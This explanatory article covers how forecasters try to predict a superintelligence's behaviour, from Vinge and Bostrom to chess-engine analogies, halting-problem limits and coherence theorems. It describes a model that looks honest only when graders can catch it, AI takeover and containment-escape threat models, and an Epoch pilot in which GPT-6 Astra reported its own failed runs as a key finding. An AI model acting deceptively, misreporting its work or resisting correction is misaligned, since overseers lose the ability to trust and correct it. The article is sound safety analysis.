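# Predicting the Behaviour of Superintelligent AI Without Direct Evidence

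## What is being predicted, and what evidence there is

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built one. AI companies, governments and researchers still make predictions about such systems, and some of their decisions (which models to train, which laws to write, which safety research to fund) depend on those predictions. Because no one can observe a superintelligence, the evidence for these predictions is always indirect.

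The words "virtually all" in that definition exclude systems that excel in only one field. A chess engine beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, so it does not count. A system could be the best mathematician in the world and still fall well short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ability.

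Most predictions assume that a superintelligence would be an agent, a system that has goals and acts in the way it believes will best achieve them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, a parent who takes a second job to pay for a child's schooling wants the money instrumentally. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system has and those its developers intended. Suppose a company wants an honest model and trains it by rewarding answers that human graders approve of. The model may end up aiming at approval instead. It would then look honest whenever the graders could spot a falsehood, so the mismatch would show only when they couldn't.

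Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Forecasters describe it by its speed, since it could in principle take days or decades.

### Three separate questions

People who ask about superintelligence may want to know when it would arrive, what it would do, or what anyone, including states, AI companies and AI systems themselves, could do about it. AI systems count because one that expects people to retrain it or shut it down may have its own ways to respond.

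Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered all three questions in a conversation with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. He thinks superintelligence could be only a few years away. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling it might work, though nobody has a strong argument that they will. He wants development to slow down now, and considers this feasible because fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could bring about much of the slowdown.

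These answers rest on different grounds, so a listener can accept any one of them and reject the others. The first depends on how quickly models are improving at software engineering and AI research, the second depends on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and the third depends on a judgement about politics. The answers still affect one another, because if those few leaders agreed to slow down, the system would arrive later and researchers would have longer to work on its goals.

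### A short history of the attempt

Long before computers existed, people feared that their creations would turn on them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, mentions *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, and treats the modern alignment problem as a refinement of these fears.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capability growth keeps accelerating. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need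 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that later writers took up.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and argued that human experience would be a poor guide to anything that followed. To get around this problem, later writers asked what could be known about such a system's behaviour without knowing its design. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different kinds of goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated two theses that are central to much of the later debate. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence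 can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a much wider public and discussed takeoff and control at length.

All four men were writing before large language models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using such models. Soares summarised the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI that does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends tends to kill people as a side effect. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, he and Yudkowsky deny that the title is a claim of certainty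 and compare it to what one shouts at a friend who is about to drink poison. Both also contributed to *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, which makes the case in five steps: AI capability does not stop at the human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; building it would then be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent that.

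### How close existing systems are

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives, which in practice means no efficient method can find it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, found a "completely new bizarre code" at the heart of the proof, built by a strange recursive construction. The paper was so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. The proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so mathematicians had good reason to believe the result even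 though, by Aaronson's account, no human yet understood it.

Six weeks later, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson advised against being sure. The next morning, according to his account in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

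The research organisation Epoch AI tested six leading models on eleven realistic tasks from its own office work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the output by the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In the October round the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failing mark, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test.

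A newer set of six models did no better in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met that standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the results will continue to show models failing the tasks that remain.

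These systems are not superintelligent by the definition above. They outperform the best humans in parts of mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but do worse than an ordinary employee at work that requires judgement. People disagree about how much this weakness should reassure anyone. Irving told Reed that the gap between easily checked tasks and "fuzzy" ones is the largest uncertainty in his own estimate, but that people rely on it too heavily.

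### Why waiting for direct evidence may not be an option

With most new technologies, people can build the thing, watch it and correct what goes wrong. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, argues that this will not work here. Several of the most basic debates about AI's future and safety remain open, he writes, and he does not expect anyone to close them before it is too late to change course. He thinks the actions of the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. His conclusion is that people must act while they still disagree, and the action he favours is a pause in AI development. (He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision.)

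Irving explains his reasoning more clearly in his conversation with Reed. Every experiment so far has used models that are subhuman in important respects. While this is true, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it when it is not. Once models are better than their supervisors, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving expects a "phase shift" at that point, and all the existing data comes from before it.

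Irving gives a small example from Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but when the team also trained it on some poetry, this good behaviour did not carry over. It still behaved well on factual questions but would readily write vile racist poems. Poetry was a mild change, and the team saw the failure at once and could fix it. Irving worries about failures that cannot be undone. A developer whose experiment yields a weak model notices and tries again, but a serious alignment failure in a superintelligence might allow no second attempt, in which case the first direct evidence would arrive together with the harm.

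One reply is that warning signs would come first. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the signs were AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. By September 2026 he judged that these signs had appeared, and he complained that people who had once said they would be the time to panic were now naming something else. His experience suggests that partial evidence does arrive but resolves less disagreement than people expected.

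Some of that reluctance is reasonable, however, because an agent that escapes in 2026 is direct evidence only about agents in 2026. If a phase shift makes today's good behaviour a poor guide to superintelligence, it also weakens the inference from today's bad behaviour. Irving's case for acting early therefore rests less on experimental results than on the difference between repairable and irreparable mistakes.

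How strongly the risk justifies an action depends on how much the action would sacrifice. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the danger was "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for, whether one puts it at 5%, 50% or 90%. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports the lecture and adds that the odds should change how much people spend on the effort, but not its direction. Research into how models work is worth paying for at almost any of those figures. A pause would sacrifice far more, and is harder to justify at 5% or less. Irving admits this trade-off, but answers that society has barely begun to use the models it has and could go on learning to use them for ten years if training stopped.

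### The kinds of indirect support

Without direct evidence, a prediction about superintelligence can still have support of five kinds, and many predictions mix them.

Good's argument is appealing because it is a deduction from assumptions and needs no data about the machine. It requires only agreement that designing machines is one of the things the machine does better than people. The argument shows that better machines would follow, but not that growth would keep accelerating. That depends on whether each round of improvement becomes too much harder than the last, which cannot be determined by logic.

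Forecasters use models fitted to past data. An economist can estimate from the historical record how much software improves when research effort grows, and then calculate what would happen if AI supplied the effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, a claim that needs this kind of calculation to support it. The weak point is that nobody has records of what happens when research effort multiplies many times over in a short period, so forecasters have to assume that the past relation between effort and improvement would still hold.

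Extrapolation continues a trend without considering its causes. Hong and colleagues expect that as AI improves, it will pass the 100% mark on more and more of Epoch's tasks, and that people will then hand those tasks over to it. Epoch already partly automates making basic charts, but one task is weak evidence of a trend. They also warn that the models may have been earning the easier points, in which case going from 65% to 100% could take longer than the score suggests.

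Bensinger and colleagues argue partly by analogy that AI will not stay at the human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The analogy is apt if research and management share the features that made such fast progress possible in Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Proving theorems is largely similar in this respect, but most of Epoch's tasks are not.

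Finally, there is expert judgement, where someone who knows the field considers everything together and gives a figure. Irving, for example, estimates that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but says in the same conversation with Reed that it could take ten or twenty. Asking more experts does not remove the uncertainty. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the largest of its kind. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 38% or 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

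## Deciding which features can be predicted

Whatever kind of support a forecaster has, the first step is to choose which features of a superintelligence's behaviour to predict. These range from the wording of its next message to whether it eventually achieves its goal. A less capable observer has little hope of predicting some of them but a fair chance of predicting others.

### Vinge's problem

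Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a passage in which Vernor Vinge recalls sending the editor John Campbell a story about a mind greater than any human's. Campbell's reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that any writer who imagines such a mind would need its intelligence to work out what it would do.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its exact moves.

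As one reader objected, a person with enough paper could work out each of Deep Blue's moves by following its program by hand, but this amounts to running the program very slowly. The rule applies to observers who have only their own abilities. A forecaster could not predict a superintelligence by running it without already having one.

### Predicting the result instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests predicting the result an agent will achieve instead of its individual actions. Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but they knew that it would try to win and was good at it. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will achieve. As a chess program improves, a human observer gets better at guessing who will win, even while getting worse at guessing the program's moves.

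Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the players are equal, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. If the gap is 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. A gap of this size really exists. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess engine Stockfish at 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. The difference of 818 points gives Stockfish about 99 points from every 100 games.

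Suppose the human guesses each of Stockfish's moves correctly half the time. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of guessing all of them is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. The human can still be 99% sure that Stockfish will win, because a huge number of different games end that way and the prediction is correct if any one of them is played.

Arbital describes a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, its opponent estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about the next move whether playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the opponent missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

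So confidence about the result comes from a belief about how the player chooses its moves. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to AI in the real world, and a page on the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, uses Stockfish to explain it. A long record of games supports the belief that Stockfish chooses moves that win. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence, so a forecaster has to argue separately that it would choose its actions to achieve a goal.

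### Errors that an observer can foresee

Yudkowsky's approach also gives forecasters a way to reject bad predictions. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. This means that you cannot predict the direction of errors in the agent's beliefs, and that it always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan you can think of.

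An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you had good reason to think its estimate was 10% too high, it could use the same reason to correct the estimate. Similarly, short-term share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

Efficiency is more useful for ruling out predictions about an AI than for making them. Suppose someone predicts that an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips would follow plan X, and a listener soon thinks of plan Y, which would make more of them. If the AI is efficient relative to the listener, the prediction is probably wrong, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X a hidden advantage. But the AI would not necessarily choose Y, since there may be a better plan that neither person has thought of.

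How much should a forecaster rely on it? Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the Arbital page that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong assumption. A system that was smarter than people in every way would have many of the effects that people worry about, but so might a system that was smarter only in some ways. (His organisation has since studied a related mathematical condition. In Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, it is that a good method of estimation should not be able to predict its own errors.)

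An April 2025 chess game in The Spectator's *Man and machine* supports Christiano here. Stockfish rated its position as essentially won. Its opponent, the engine Leela Chess Zero, then sacrificed its queen to reach a position that Stockfish had misjudged but humans can easily understand. Stockfish is therefore not efficient relative to strong human players in every position, though it would still beat all of them.

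### When the goal is unknown

The chess prediction holds only if the observer knows the engine's goal, skill decides the game, and both sides start with the same pieces. A forecaster cannot assume any of these conditions with a superintelligence.

The more capable an agent is, the more the result depends on its goal. A chess engine as strong as Stockfish that tried to lose would usually lose. An observer who did not know whether this engine or Stockfish was playing could not predict the winner, however large the rating gap.

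Some predictions are possible without knowing exactly what a superintelligence wants. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could reasonably conclude that it moves energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy is for, because energy is useful for so many purposes. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some outcomes whatever anyone wants. In a comment on Vinge's essay, Nick Bostrom suggested that since people will create the first superintelligences, a forecaster could list the values those people are likely to have and expect the world to end up arranged according to one of those values. Bostrom's suggestion works only if developers can give a system the values they intend.

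### When skill makes little difference

Skill stops mattering when a task is very easy. Any careful adult can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, because the game has few positions and people already know the best move in each. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* notes that this includes AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, provided that the game stays confined to the board. An opponent that could bribe or distract the other player would be playing a much more complicated game.

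Skill also stops mattering when a task is too hard for anyone. Long-range weather forecasting is the standard example. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If *ε* is the error at the start, *Δ* the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, and *τ* the time in which errors double, then the forecast is useful for

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

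Better measurement extends a forecast only a little, because the forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors doubled every two days, to take an illustrative figure, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40. No realistic improvement would let a superintelligence predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, so a forecaster should not predict that it would succeed at anything that requires such knowledge.

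The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues more broadly that uncertainty accumulates in any forecast, which fundamentally limits how intelligent a decision can be. Kaj Sotala quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and accepts that there are limits, but replies that humans may be far from them. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events. Its best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, so forecasting ability varies widely even among humans.

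An agent can also often reach its goal without a forecast. A farmer who can irrigate, for example, does not need to know when it will rain. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain domains in which good moves still reliably improve the odds. A forecaster can expect the more skilful side to win more often in such domains, but should be less confident about any single contest than in chess.

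### When the stronger side starts with less

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat a superhuman engine. Titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal should win about one even game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding serious blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. By the same formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the missing queen was worth roughly 2,800 points to this player against this engine. A missing rook was worth much less, and titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

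The experiment's apparent result, that a large enough advantage in resources cancels any advantage in skill, may reflect how Stockfish was trained. It had learned to play even games against strong opponents and had not learned to set problems for a weak one. Ordinary versions of Leela had similar trouble. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that in early 2024 the network played without its queen at about the level of a decent club player.

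Leela's developers then trained networks specially for games with missing pieces, and the results improved so much that a later reviewer of titotal's post thought its main finding "severely undermined". In March 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. He reports in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games. After he gave the humans more time, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, won the prize by 20 to 14. None of the other grandmasters came close to an even score.

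Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock, since human players blunder less when they have time to think. But Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which describes a match of slow games between Leela and 19 strong players, mostly with an extra rook for the human, concludes that a rook no longer guarantees a master the win. Results from casual online games probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win easily may move on to something harder, and that many may play too fast because Leela does. Leela does lose to almost anyone when it starts with enough pieces missing. One commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat it within ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

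Some handicaps are therefore too large for any amount of skill to overcome, but titotal's games gave a poor estimate of how large. They measured the handicap needed to beat one engine that had never trained for such games. Any test of whether an existing AI system can overcome a disadvantage has the same problem, since the system may fail only because it was unprepared.

Titotal cautioned that chess reveals little about how large an advantage humanity would need over a hostile superintelligence. Outside chess there are secrets, new technologies and allies who change sides, all of which favour the more intelligent party. But an AI discovered early might depend on its opponents for electricity. A forecaster who predicts that a superintelligence would achieve its goals therefore has to specify what resources it would start with.

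### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Some computer scientists have argued that predicting a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

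This is Vinge's principle again, and it counts against claims to predict every decision, but not against claims to predict a few. A child, for example, can predict that a superintelligence would work out that two and two make four. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* is more exact because it limits the claim of impossibility to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win. He also cites physicists who found that some processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can know their details without running them.

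He still concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, which does not follow from the proof. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but a programmer can prove that an engine that only chooses from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one. It is hard to say whether anyone could do something similar for a superintelligence, because nobody has a list of all the safe things it could do.

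### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) relies on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever. Determining which will happen for a given program and input is called the halting problem, and Turing showed that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

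Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to harm. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T ever finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or all lack.

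The proof is correct, but it applies only to a checker that has to work on all programs, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but there are many proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

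Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own operation, so predicting it would mean predicting all of them. CSER answers that developers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a system that could run any program would have reasons to run some and not others. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

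A recent result in mathematics shows that many individual cases can be decided even when no single method decides them all. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with n internal states can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. No procedure can calculate S(n) for every n. Alfonseca and colleagues used Busy Beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be, and noted that about 40 of the five-state machines remained unsolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since solved them all. They proved that S(5) is 47,176,870 by determining, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it ever stops. They wrote methods that each worked on a large family of machines, then handled the last 13 individually.

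However, some particular programs are extremely hard to predict. Blanchard and colleagues describe six-state machines for which nobody has worked out whether they stop, and a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Mathematicians could not say what the 744-state machine would do until November 2026, when the AI-assisted proof that Aaronson described showed that it runs forever. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, it will never stop, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. CSER's reply therefore shows only that a prediction about a particular program may be possible.

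The theorems do rule out a perfect safety test for every possible AI system, including a test carried out by another AI. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any test must have some rate of error. But a test can avoid approving harmful programs if it approves only programs it can prove safe, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. Most of the methods behind the Busy Beaver result work similarly. They show that a machine never stops by finding a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never stops. A safety proof could take the same form by finding a set of situations that an AI system can never leave and in which it never causes harm.

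For a superintelligence, someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a proof and then find such a set for a system that learns and acts on the whole world. Alfonseca and colleagues note that existing verification techniques handle only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. CSER agrees that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and considers their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

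## Modelling the system as a rational agent

The chess prediction works because the observer knows that Stockfish plays the moves most likely to win. When nobody knows a system's design, forecasters usually assume a more general rule. They model the system as an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They then work out what this agent would do and predict that the real system will do roughly the same.

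### Expected utility

For an action *a*, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over every possible state of the world *s*, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to that state, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of taking action *a* in it.

Suppose a chess engine can either force a draw or play a risky line that wins 60% of the time and loses the rest. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the risky line has an expected utility of 0.6 and the draw 0.5, so the engine plays the risky line. If a draw is enough to win the tournament, it is worth as much as a win, and the engine forces the draw.

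In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it follows this formula if and only if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
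- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

The agent need not calculate anything for this to hold. A forecaster cares only that its choices fit the formula.

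Human choices often violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. No set of utilities produces both of the choices these people make.

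### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting an AI system to do better is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader $1 to swap A for C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer. The trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, and a hundred rounds would cost the agent $300.

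An agent can lose this way even without a trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to quantities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, or a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. If he buys the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. When he can't save more lives by moving money between options, he spends as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one. This pattern is only approximate when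 some options are too large for the money he has left. Yudkowsky calls a choice like buying the transplant a dominated strategy, because another available strategy does better by the chooser's own standards.

### From money pumps to capable AI

Omohundro put forward an argument in 2007 and 2008 that uses these losses to predict how advanced AI would behave, and Yudkowsky developed it. It has four steps:

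1. An agent that breaks the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Developers, competition between companies, and AI systems that help to design their successors will all select against such waste.
3. A sufficiently capable system will therefore meet the conditions, or come close.
4. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, such a system acts as if it maximises expected utility.

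Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. He suggests that this may not matter to human observers, because an inconsistency too subtle for a powerful machine to fix would also be too subtle for them to see. This is the efficiency assumption again, and Stockfish's misjudgement against Leela is a counterexample here too.

### What the theorems prove

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), disputes the first step. People who make the argument often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links conditions on preferences to expected utility but does not involve losses. The Dutch book arguments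 do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

The money pumps rest on assumptions about how the agent trades. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would lead them to choose it. If they still cannot choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

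An agent with such a gap can protect itself from exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer the album to that either. It would end up with the egg it started with and a dollar less. With the policy, once it has given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that, if the agent knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy blocks every money pump for completeness without ever making the agent act against its preferences. The agent is then safe from these money pumps even though it does not maximise expected utility.

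A critic in the comments replied that hardly anyone believed the strict claim, and that an extremely powerful AI could meet the conditions except in one case that never comes up. This is a fair answer to small exceptions, but an agent could also lack a preference about something important. An agent that had no preference between shutting down today and shutting down next year, and wouldn't give up anything to get either, would behave very differently from one that always had a preference. Thornley hopes to make use of this. By his account, researchers at MIRI assumed completeness when they tried to design goal-directed agents that accept correction, and the design problem is easier without that assumption.

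### Whether optimisation would remove every inconsistency

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of the argument, and refers readers to criticisms by Thornley and another philosopher, Adam Bales. Bales doubts the second step. He points out that companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the money pump. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

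| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Competition has not driven out majority voting, presumably because rivals rarely get the chance to exploit the cycle, or because voting has advantages that outweigh this weakness.

Bales argues that the same could be true of an AI system. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the system's preferences and control something it wants. Such a trader could also lie or use better knowledge of the market, and both work just as well against a perfectly consistent agent. Consistency also has drawbacks. Finding the action with the highest expected utility is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, and training effort that goes into removing cycles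 from the system's preferences can't go into other things, such as teaching it finance.

Bales sees a further difficulty with continuity, which is that an agent can violate it without facing a certain loss. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might pay a cent to avoid a 10% chance of it, and also a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That looks strange, but with each cent the AI buys a lower chance of an outcome it wants to avoid.

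Bales thinks a weaker version of the second step survives these objections. Optimisation should remove inconsistencies that a system encounters often and that cause it large losses, as well as those that people could easily exploit. An expected-utility model is therefore more reliable for predicting a system's routine planning and trading than its choices in rare or artificial situations.

### Any behaviour maximises something

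Even certainty that a system maximises expected utility would, on its own, predict nothing about it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows this with a simple construction. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what a system does after every possible history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

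The system gets the maximum score at every step for doing what it actually does. A robot that only twitches on the floor maximises a utility function of this kind. So does the agent that paid $3 to get back to A, if it valued that exact series of swaps.

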